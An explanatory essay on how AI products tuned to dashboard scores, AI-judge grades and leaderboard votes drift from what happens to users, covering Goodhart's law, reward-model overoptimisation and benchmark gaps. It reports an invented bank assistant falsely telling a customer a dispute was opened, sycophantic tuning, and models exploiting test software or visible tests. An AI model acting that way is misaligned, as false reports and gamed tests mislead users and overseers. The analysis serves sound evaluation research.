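# AI products tuned to dashboard metrics that diverge from what happens to users

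## From a user's outcome to a number on a dashboard

Companies that build products on AI models use numbers to guide their decisions, such as scores on test questions, grades that one model gives another model's answers, and the share of users who click a thumbs-up or come back. Ideally, a company would know the user outcome, meaning what happens to a person because of the product, such as a problem solved, a correct decision or a harm. Outcomes are often slow, costly or impossible to observe, so teams use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome. A proxy becomes a metric target once a team, a person or a training process is rewarded for raising it. A product tuned to a metric target can score better every quarter while its users do no better, or do worse. Schools, hospitals and central banks had this problem long before software companies did. It is worse in AI products because software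 now does much of the grading, and because training can push a model directly towards a score.

### One conversation at a bank

Suppose a bank gives its customers an AI assistant, a language-model chatbot that can look up accounts, explain policies and use the bank's internal tools. A customer, Dana, finds a $240 hotel charge on her credit card for a booking she cancelled, and asks the assistant to dispute it. The assistant apologises, explains the policy correctly, and writes that it has opened a dispute and that a provisional credit will arrive within 48 hours. Dana thanks it and closes the window. But the assistant never used the tool that creates a dispute, so no dispute exists.

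The bank's software logs the events of the chat: seven messages, no tool errors, no thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and no transfer to a human. That night an AI judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs, scores the transcript against a rubric of weighted written criteria. It gives the chat 94 out of 100 because the tone was courteous, the policy was correct and the customer accepted the answer. That score is averaged with the week's other 10,000 or so. A dashboard shows the average, 86.2, which the team has promised to raise to 88 by the end of the quarter. Dana's chat also raises the containment rate, the share of support contacts that end without transfer to a human agent. A few weeks later, still expecting the credit, she pays $240 less than her card bill, and the bank charges her interest.

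The story is invented, but it closely resembles real complaints. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, quotes a customer whose bank's chat service promised a dispute and a conditional credit within 48 hours. The following week the customer could find neither. Another chat agent confirmed that nobody had opened the dispute and promised to open it, but 48 hours later it still had not appeared. A different customer got stuck in a loop with a virtual assistant on the day a card payment was due, and expected a late fee as a result.

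The weekly average would barely change even if the judge caught such failures. Suppose 40 of 10,000 chats end like Dana's, and the judge gives each of them zero instead of 94. The average falls by less than 0.4 points. A warmer sign-off that raises every grade by half a point would more than offset that drop.

### The chain of stand-ins

The dashboard relies on a series of proxies for what Dana needed, which was her $240. Before release, a score on test conversations stands in for how the assistant will behave with live customers. After release, two weeks of live behaviour stand in for lasting benefit.

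Offline evaluation means scoring a system on a fixed set of inputs before it reaches real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's offline evaluations "as a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". How good the proxy is depends partly on what the grader looks at. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, where an agent may write that it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. Its sample test for a refund request combines an AI judge, which looks for empathy and a clear explanation, with a check that the system shows the refund as processed. An equivalent check at Dana's bank would have caught the missing dispute.

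No grader can make up for customers missing from the test set, though. Teams write tests for the customers they can picture. According to the CFPB report, customers with limited English struggle with chatbots that respond only to particular phrasing. If the bank's 500 test conversations are all in fluent English, a perfect score doesn't measure how well the chatbot serves these customers.

Live traffic includes people the test set missed. The usual tool is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions and compares their behaviour. The treatment effect is the change in a metric that one version causes relative to the other. Random assignment lets analysts credit the change to the new version rather than to something like a bank holiday. But the test can't show what happened to users whose experience the metric doesn't capture.

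Most users give no feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that users of a coding assistant at Google left thumbs feedback on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Surveys get more responses, but *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) still reports missing answers for 83.78% of the chat sessions it studied. Among those who did answer, 45% were very satisfied and 14% very dissatisfied. The users who respond may also not represent the rest. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, cautions that users who click a thumb are self-selected and that the chats they rate may differ systematically from ordinary ones.

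Teams therefore try to infer satisfaction from behaviour. *TRACE* (2026) describes a detector that searches logs for thumbs-down clicks, tool failures, abrupt exits, rephrased questions and signs of frustration. It weights each signal by reliability and sends a session for diagnosis if the highest weighted score reaches 0.7 or if there is an explicit signal such as a thumbs-down. Dana's chat contains none of these signals. She left content because the assistant had told her something false.

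A customer's silence is hard to interpret even when the customer knows that the chat has failed. *Silent Abandonment in Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and Goldberg, 2023) studies customers who give up on a text conversation without saying so, which leaves the company unsure how many gave up and how long they were willing to wait. Some grading rules treat the absence of complaint as a good experience. Under one contact-centre rubric, in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), the grader records a good experience if the customer was positive or neutral and showed no dissatisfaction at the end of the call. This is fair to employees, who should not lose marks because a caller was reserved, but the grade is weak evidence that the caller's problem was resolved.

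*What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) gives some idea of how much an AI judge misses. Potteiger, who works for a company whose platform does this kind of analysis, had GPT-5.4 estimate customer satisfaction in 70,450 support chats from an online fundraising platform. Customers had rated only 5.55% of the chats. For those, the model's estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none. The model flagged 31% of the 355 chats that customers had rated low and missed the other 245 or so. One customer wrote civilly about a refund that would not go through, thanked the agent, and gave the lowest rating. The model's estimates for the 94% of chats without a rating can't be checked this way.

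Short tests can miss other failures. A two-week test of the bank's assistant ends before Dana's next card bill arrives, so the data don't include her interest charge. A short test can also miss rare, severe failures that happen while it is running. Teams often add a guardrail metric, which must not worsen if a change is to ship, whatever happens to the main target. Suppose the bank sets a guardrail on errors that cost a customer more than $1,000, and that these occur once in 10,000 chats. A test with 20,000 chats on each version should produce about two such errors per version. If the new version doubles the risk, the bank might see four against two, a gap that chance alone often produces. The guardrail is sensible, but a test this short is very unlikely to detect the added risk.

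Developers can also train the product itself on a proxy. A reward model learns to predict a rating or reaction, and developers use its predictions to train another model. If the bank built a reward model from thumbs clicks, the small minority of users who click would shape the answers everyone receives. OpenAI added a training signal from thumbs data to its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

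### Goodhart's law

The best-known account of how proxies fail comes from British monetary policy. Economists at the Bank of England had fitted equations to data from the 1960s that linked the amount of money people and firms held to incomes, prices and interest rates. One of the economists concluded in 1972 that such equations could usefully guide policy. By then the Bank had changed the conditions behind them. In 1971 it lifted its ceilings on lending, and the banks began to compete for large deposits. Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* found that the equation for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, predicted too little growth in nine of the next ten quarters.

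Charles Goodhart, a monetary adviser at the Bank, drew the general lesson in a 1975 paper. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) quotes it as saying that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Steele's example is wedding rings. Ring sales may well predict births a year or so later, but if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without them. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a shorter version in 1997, and Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target. This can happen without anyone cheating. The Bank's equations described behaviour under rules that later changed.

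### Three complaints that sound alike

Some metrics were never any good, though people invoke Goodhart's law for almost any metric that disappoints. In *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (2025), Hamel Husain, a consultant who has worked with more than 30 companies on AI products, describes teams that celebrated a 10% rise in a "helpfulness score" while their users still struggled with basic tasks. Such a score may lack criterion validity, the degree to which a score predicts the external outcome it is meant to serve.

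Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for it directly in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*. They had an AI judge grade 60 conversations between human sales agents and customers of a Chinese matchmaking platform on seven qualities, then compared the grades with whether the customers went on to pay. Skill at drawing out the customer's needs correlated with payment at 0.37, while memory for earlier details had almost no correlation (0.02). The plain average of all seven qualities correlated at 0.27, lower than the best single quality, because it included qualities that had little relation to payment. Sixty conversations is a small sample, and the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But the result doesn't depend on optimisation. The problem is in what the rubric counts, so a team can find it before tuning anything.

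Optimisation can also make a metric less reliable than it was when the team chose it. Suppose Dana's bank telephones a sample of customers in January and finds that chats with high grades mostly ended in solved problems. The team then spends a quarter tuning the assistant and discovers that closing with "Are we all set?" raises the grade, because polite customers answer yes and the rubric rewards explicit acceptance. By April the grade has risen, but the share of solved problems has not changed. The January check was correct, but the assistant was not yet asking that question. To detect the change, the bank would need to call another sample of customers after the tuning.

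A metric can also be right on average and wrong for some users. Suppose a new version of a bank's assistant raises the share of solved problems by 2 percentage points for the 95% of customers who write fluent English, and lowers it by 20 points for the other 5%. The dashboard would accurately show an overall rise of 0.9 points, but not the decline for the smaller group. Even a better judge or a longer test wouldn't reveal that decline unless somebody split the results by group.

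The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a team has tuned its product past the point where a good rubric still tracks user outcomes, replacing the rubric does not help. Another overall validity check does not help customers whose poor outcomes are hidden by the average.

### Why teams use proxies anyway

Speed is one reason. Anthropic's engineers point out that a team can run automated tests on every code change, whereas an A/B test takes days or weeks to reach a reliable result and covers only versions the company has released to users. Dana's outcome takes even longer, and a team that waited a billing cycle to judge each change would make about a dozen changes a year.

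Cost is another obstacle to tracking users' outcomes. The CFPB report cites an estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per interaction compared with a human agent. A follow-up call to every customer would probably cost more than the chatbot saves.

Teams can also use proxies to settle disagreements. Two engineers who read the same specification may disagree about how the assistant should handle an unusual case, and writing a test for that case forces them to decide. When Husain worked with the software company Honeycomb, even the specialist whose judgement set the standard noticed, while reviewing outputs, that he had been treating certain edge cases inconsistently. It took three rounds of revision for the AI judge to agree with him more than 90% of the time. Such agreement is useful, but it doesn't establish criterion validity, which requires the score to track what happens to users. Two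 careful graders who saw only the transcript, and not what happened to Dana afterwards, would agree that her chat went well.

Teams rarely have perfect knowledge to use in place of imperfect metrics. Husain reports that when teams lose faith in their metrics, they fall back on gut feeling and anecdote. A narrow proxy closely tied to the user's task can help a lot. Nurture Boss, which makes an assistant for the apartment industry, read conversations and found that its product mishandled most requests involving dates. It built tests for those requests and raised the success rate on them from 33% to 95%.

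Even with better measurement, the user and the company may want different things. If the bank could observe every outcome instantly and for free, it would still have to choose which outcomes to improve. Dana wants her interest charge refunded, and the bank earns that interest. The CFPB report suggests that automated systems may be less likely than staff to waive fees, and that some firms may deploy them for that reason. The matchmaking study has a milder form of the same gap. The service charged parents between ¥469 and ¥1,688 for help in finding a partner for a grown-up son or daughter, and Chen and colleagues judged the rubric by whether the parents paid. By giving more weight to the qualities that predicted payment, they raised the rubric's correlation with payment from 0.27 to 0.35 in the same sample. That makes the rubric a better guide to revenue, but they did not test whether anyone's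 son or daughter met a partner.

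## Why tuning to an imperfect score widens its error

Choosing the version with the highest score, or training a model to raise its score, favours whatever raises the score, including factors unrelated to the user. The harder a team selects for a high score, the more those factors add to it.

### Four ways a proxy fails

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

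Regressional failure can occur whenever a score is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. A product team does something similar when it tests ten wordings of a greeting and ships the one with the most thumbs-up clicks. The winning greeting is probably decent, but luck probably also raised its click count.

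In extremal failure, a score correlates with what it is meant to measure over the usual range but not outside it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates this with answer length. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, it learns to score length highly, and a model trained against it writes answers longer than any in that data. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better. A bank customer may prefer three paragraphs about a disputed charge to one line, but would not want twelve pages.

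Length can also mislead for a causal reason. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer adds no information. The bank's "Are we all set?" has the same defect, since asking customers to accept an answer does not solve their problem. Presentation certainly wins votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adjusted the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, for length and formatting, and the order of the models changed. (Some of that formatting may really have made answers easier to read, which the adjustment can't show.)

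Adversarial failure happens when a person or model deliberately works against the measure. A coding assistant graded on passing tests might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a report from the evaluation organisation METR in which leading models exploited the testing software or visible test cases instead of doing the task. The survey adds that such cases don't show how common the behaviour is.

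All four mechanisms can produce a rising score and a flat outcome, so that pattern alone doesn't show which one is at work, and the remedies differ. A fresh test can show whether a high score was luck, but finding out whether length helps requires an experiment that changes length and little else. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore call the four categories "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" until someone has evidence of the mechanism itself.

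### How much of a winning score is luck

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a team builds 20 variants of an assistant. Each has a true value *t*, meaning how much more it helps users than the average variant does. The team can't see *t*. It sees a score *p* = *t* + *e*, where *e* is noise from testing on a limited number of chats. Assume that *t* and *e* are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The expected true value of a variant with score *p* is then

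*p* × var(*t*) / (var(*t*) + var(*e*)).

This follows because, for normal variables, the best prediction of *t* from *p* is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of *t* and *p* divided by the variance of *p*. Because the noise is independent of the true value, the covariance is var(*t*), and the variance of *p* is var(*t*) plus the variance of the noise. If these two variances are equal, the true value and the noise are interchangeable, so each accounts on average for half of any given score.

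Suppose both variances are 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score should be about 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64. The expected true gain is half of that, 1.32, which is also the score the team should expect if it runs the winner through a second test of the same size. A manager who sees the lower score may conclude that the product has got worse, when the first score was higher only because of luck.

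Testing more variants widens the gap between the winner's score and its true gain. With two variants, the expected winning score is 0.80 and the expected true gain is 0.40. With 100 variants, they are 3.55 and 1.77. A noisier test also widens the gap. If the noise variance is 4 instead of 1, the top-scoring of 20 variants has a higher expected score, 4.18, but a smaller expected true gain, 0.84.

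The true gain is positive in all these cases, and it grows with the number of variants. Picking the variant with the top score is still the best the team can do with the information it has. Noise of this kind exaggerates the gain without making the product worse. The team can easily correct for it by testing the same variant several times to estimate the noise, then shrinking the winning score by the formula. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of Goodhart failure as apparently the easiest to beat.

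That reassurance depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error, and finds only a weak effect when the error is normally distributed. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are common enough that the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the very highest scores. For example, a grading script might occasionally crash and record full marks. Most variants with a perfect score might then be ones that crashed the script, and the team would do better to investigate the top-scoring variant than to ship it.

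### When a higher score means a worse product

A product can get worse as its score rises only if the team can raise the score by doing something that harms users. Ordinary noise can't explain this.

Suppose a team can put effort into quality, *q*, and flattery, *f*. The AI judge scores both equally, so the score is *q* + *f*. Users benefit from quality, but flattery harms them by the square of its amount, so the outcome is *q* − *f*². A little flattery does almost no harm, but a lot is harmful because it means telling customers that nonexistent disputes are going well.

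Effort carries a penalty of (*q*² + *f*²)/(2λ), where λ (lambda) stands for optimisation pressure. A higher λ lowers the penalty for a given amount of effort, as more engineers, more computing power or a longer training run might. The team chooses *q* and *f* to maximise the score minus this penalty. One more unit of quality adds 1 to the score and *q*/λ to the penalty, so the team increases *q* until *q* = λ. The same calculation gives *f* = λ for flattery. The score is therefore 2λ and the outcome is λ − λ².

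| Pressure λ | Quality *q* | Flattery *f* | Score 2λ | Outcome λ − λ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | −0.75 |

As λ goes from 0.25 to 0.5, better quality adds 0.25 to the outcome and extra flattery takes away 0.1875, so users gain slightly. Between 0.5 and 1, quality adds another 0.5 but flattery takes away 0.75. The outcome peaks at λ = 0.5, where the harm from a little more flattery equals the benefit from a little more quality. At λ = 1 users are back where they started, and at 1.5 they are worse off than if the team had done nothing, even though the score rises in a straight line throughout.

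Below the peak, the score and the outcome rise together. A team that checked its metric only in that range would find perfect agreement and have no warning of what happens at 1.5.

Quality also keeps improving as λ rises. The assistant at λ = 1.5 gives answers six times as good as the one at 0.25, and its developers could honestly show evidence of this. If the team had capped flattery at 0.2 while keeping λ at 1.5, the outcome would have been 1.46 instead of −0.75. But the score would have been 1.7 instead of 3, which would look like a serious regression on the dashboard.

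The inverted U depends on the assumption that harm accelerates. If every unit of flattery did half a unit of harm, the outcome would be λ/2 and would keep rising with pressure. If every unit did two units of harm, users would be worse off from the start. We can't determine from the algebra which of these cases a real product resembles.

### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured this shape in language models. Asking people whether answers keep improving as a model is trained against a reward model takes a great many human judgements, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the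 gold model.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the model itself. The researchers measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's with a quantity called KL divergence, and wrote *d* for its square root. With the original model's gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted the gold score:

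- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data. Roughly, α is how fast the true score rises at first, and β is how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The best-of-*n* formula has the same form as the outcome in the flattery model, λ − λ², where α and β both equal 1. Under the best-of-*n* formula, the true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

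Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the models trained on them could move further from the original model before the gold score fell. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than chance. An optimised model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the process than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score available at a given distance.

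Gao and colleagues also derived the luck formula and used it to rule out luck as a full explanation. With normal noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise. Instead it fell, which they attribute mainly to extremal failure, where answers drift outside the range covered by the proxy's labeled data.

The experiment's main weakness is its gold model, which can't show what happens when human raters are mistaken about what is good for them. Such mistakes create a second gap between score and outcome. The experiment also used GPT-3-era models, which the researchers thought were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

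The pattern has held up fairly well since. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts used as the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review, concludes that over-optimisation is remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. It also notes that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but helps less each time.

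The most substantial revision concerns how much data a given amount of optimisation needs, which Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on the true gain that grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*, where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. They repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gold score.

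The exact curve is less certain than that suggests, because a plain logarithm of *M* fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Both curves fitted clearly better than one in which gains grow in proportion to the data, which is what matters for a product team. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but the square root of log *M* by only 1.4. A team that wants to push its model much further will therefore need far more human feedback, and without it the team risks going over the peak. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with human raters, so their result has the same gap as the original.

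Better reward models don't necessarily remove the limit either. Many are now language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes such a model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers from the quality of a model trained on its verdicts. The 2026 review finds that an evaluator that reasons better is not necessarily harder to over-optimise. An AI judge's accuracy figure, however high, comes from answers that nobody had yet tuned to score well with it.

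### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, became the industry's best-known ranking of language models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model, and only a few points separate the leading models. Developers advertise their models' rankings, which gives them a strong reason to select for a high score.

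In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers were testing many unreleased versions of a model at once. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Only publicly released models got a published score, so a developer could test a batch, release the best performer and leave the other scores unpublished, as in the 20-variant calculation but with real votes.

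Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much scores could differ by luck. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the advantage from testing many variants, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for its size: about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The paper discloses that most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

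The leaderboard's operator, LMArena, objected strongly. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had picked. In LMArena's own simulation, the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes each gained around 11 points, and the gain shrank towards zero as new votes arrived. LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the researchers' simulation does not separate real differences between variants from random error in their scores. It also argues that helping a developer find a variant that is really better is part of a benchmark's job.

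LMArena has the better case on how much luck can raise a score. The identical copies had margins of error of about ±20 points. If those are the usual 95% intervals, a 17-point gap between two copies is unremarkable. With margins that wide, the best of 50 identical copies would gain a bit over 20 points from luck, though more votes would reduce that advantage. The gain is still enough to pass several competitors on a crowded leaderboard, at least for a while, and a developer that submitted only one model would not get it.

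I find the note's second argument less convincing as a defence of the ranking, because "really better" here means better at winning votes. If visitors like enthusiasm and emojis, a developer who tests 27 variants will tend to find the most enthusiastic one. Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but that variant will keep winning however many people vote, because it still flatters them.

According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, an experimental version of Llama 4 reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard with long, expressive answers full of emojis. The version Meta released to the public was more concise. Meta had labelled the leaderboard entry experimental, but many people assumed it was the same model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to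 optimize for human preference". Nobody measured whether the chattier version helped people less. The episode shows how far a leaderboard position can depend on style, and that the position may belong to a model the public can't use.

Singh and colleagues also tried training on the leaderboard's data. When they raised its share of the training mix from zero to 70%, their model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show a similar gain among human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its scores correlate at 98.6% with the leaderboard's. But such a correlation may not hold for a model trained to do well on one of the two.

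Arena has since changed several rules. In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began marking a score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release, until the model received enough new votes to address the role of luck in the earlier score. Developers who offer a model on the site ahead of its general release must now confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every variant's score and limit the number of variants, suggesting three at a time. But under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still allows multiple variants, subject to capacity, and sends the results of anonymous tests to the developer privately.

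Arena has also tried to change what the score rewards. Since July 2026 it has offered a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, for which it labelled more than 2 million claims from real conversations. Accuracy has a default weight of 25%, which Arena says makes it essentially impossible for a model that is not factual to reach the top. In the flattery model, this penalizes one kind of *f*, the confident falsehood, but leaves voters to judge padding that looks harmless.

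AutoEval, which Arena launched the same month, uses a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes to rank a new model in under an hour. Arena reports a rank correlation above 0.98 with live scores for models released after the training data ended, and suggests using AutoEval to shortlist candidates from a large pool. This is probably good advice for a developer with 30 quite different models, but it is riskier for one with 30 near-identical variants, because AutoEval's accuracy passes 90% only when the true gap between two models is more than 10 points. A developer who trained a model against this kind of predictor would be repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment, with Arena's voters in place of the gold model.

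## Offline test scores and AI judges

Most of the scores a product team sees before release involve no users, unlike Arena's votes, which at least come from people. Such a score can overstate how well the product will work for users even if every grade is correct, and an AI judge adds its own errors.

### Medical advice with and without the patient

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a chatbot's medical skill helps the person who consults it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

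The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 responses.

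For comparison, the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models. They also had a language model play the patient and consult the chatbot, which is a common and inexpensive way to test a product before release.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
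| People using chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at identifying what might be wrong. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot group.

Much of the loss came from what people told the chatbot. The models almost always found a relevant condition when they had the whole scenario, but they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out necessary information. Participants also had trouble choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, so people were barely better than chance at picking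 out the good suggestions. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither of the usual offline tests would have predicted these results. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, the models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The simulated patients looked more realistic, but their success on a scenario was only weakly related to real people's success at choosing a course of action, and unrelated to real people's success at naming conditions. The simulated patients also varied far less than people do. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated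 patients chose the right course of action or none did.

The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully or less carefully. The models date from 2024, and today's are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether the people using them will also do better. A current model might well ask about symptoms a patient leaves out, but an exam question that lists every symptom can't test whether it does.

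Offline tests also tend to leave out what a product has stored about its user. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste the same questions into their own accounts, and put those questions to the same models without any user's memory. When asked for companies to recommend, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without memory and 35% of the time in users' accounts. A team can therefore test one set of answers and ship another, though the difference isn't necessarily a fault, since more varied recommendations may suit people better. Wang and colleagues also simulated ten users and had models take the same multiple-choice exam for each. One model's scores varied across those users by about as much as the 3.7 points that separated first place from fifth on a public leaderboard.

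### Passing the test and doing the job

Software should be easier to grade than medical advice, because a program can check whether code works. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, takes 500 real issues from open-source projects and counts a model's fix as correct if it passes automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code) compares those tests with the judgement of the people who maintain the projects. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of the issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

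The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, which METR estimated by mixing in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, which turns a 34% approval rate into a score of 50%. The adjusted approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

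Some rejections were for style problems, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions, which the project's users might never notice. Others were for fixes that broke something else or did not solve the reported problem. Valid fixes rarely failed the tests. When METR had maintainers review fixes that had failed, covering 27 issues, they found a valid fix for only one issue.

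Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a fix after review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind current ones. The study provides only weak evidence that the gap is growing. The maintainers' approval rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR looked only at models that led the field on release.

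Much newer models have a similar problem with other kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index of what models can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

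An earlier round in October used 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that that round's leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. They suggest several reasons why benchmarks overstate what models can do at work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Real tasks also require finding the relevant context first.

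A company can't assume that the model at the top of an index will meet the company's own standards. However, a few tasks at one organisation are weak evidence about other workplaces, and a model that completes two-thirds of a job may still save someone an afternoon of work.

Grading work like this takes a lot of expert time, so many teams give the job to a model.

### How an AI judge produces a score

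Chen and colleagues, for example, used an AI judge to grade sales conversations on a Chinese matchmaking platform. They first chose 60 conversations to grade, 25 that had led to a sale and 35 that had not. A random sample of that size would probably have contained no sales, because only 319 of the 59,316 conversations in the platform's logs had ended in one. A team testing a chatbot before release would instead run it on a fixed set of inputs, perhaps repeating each one several times because the same model can answer the same question differently.

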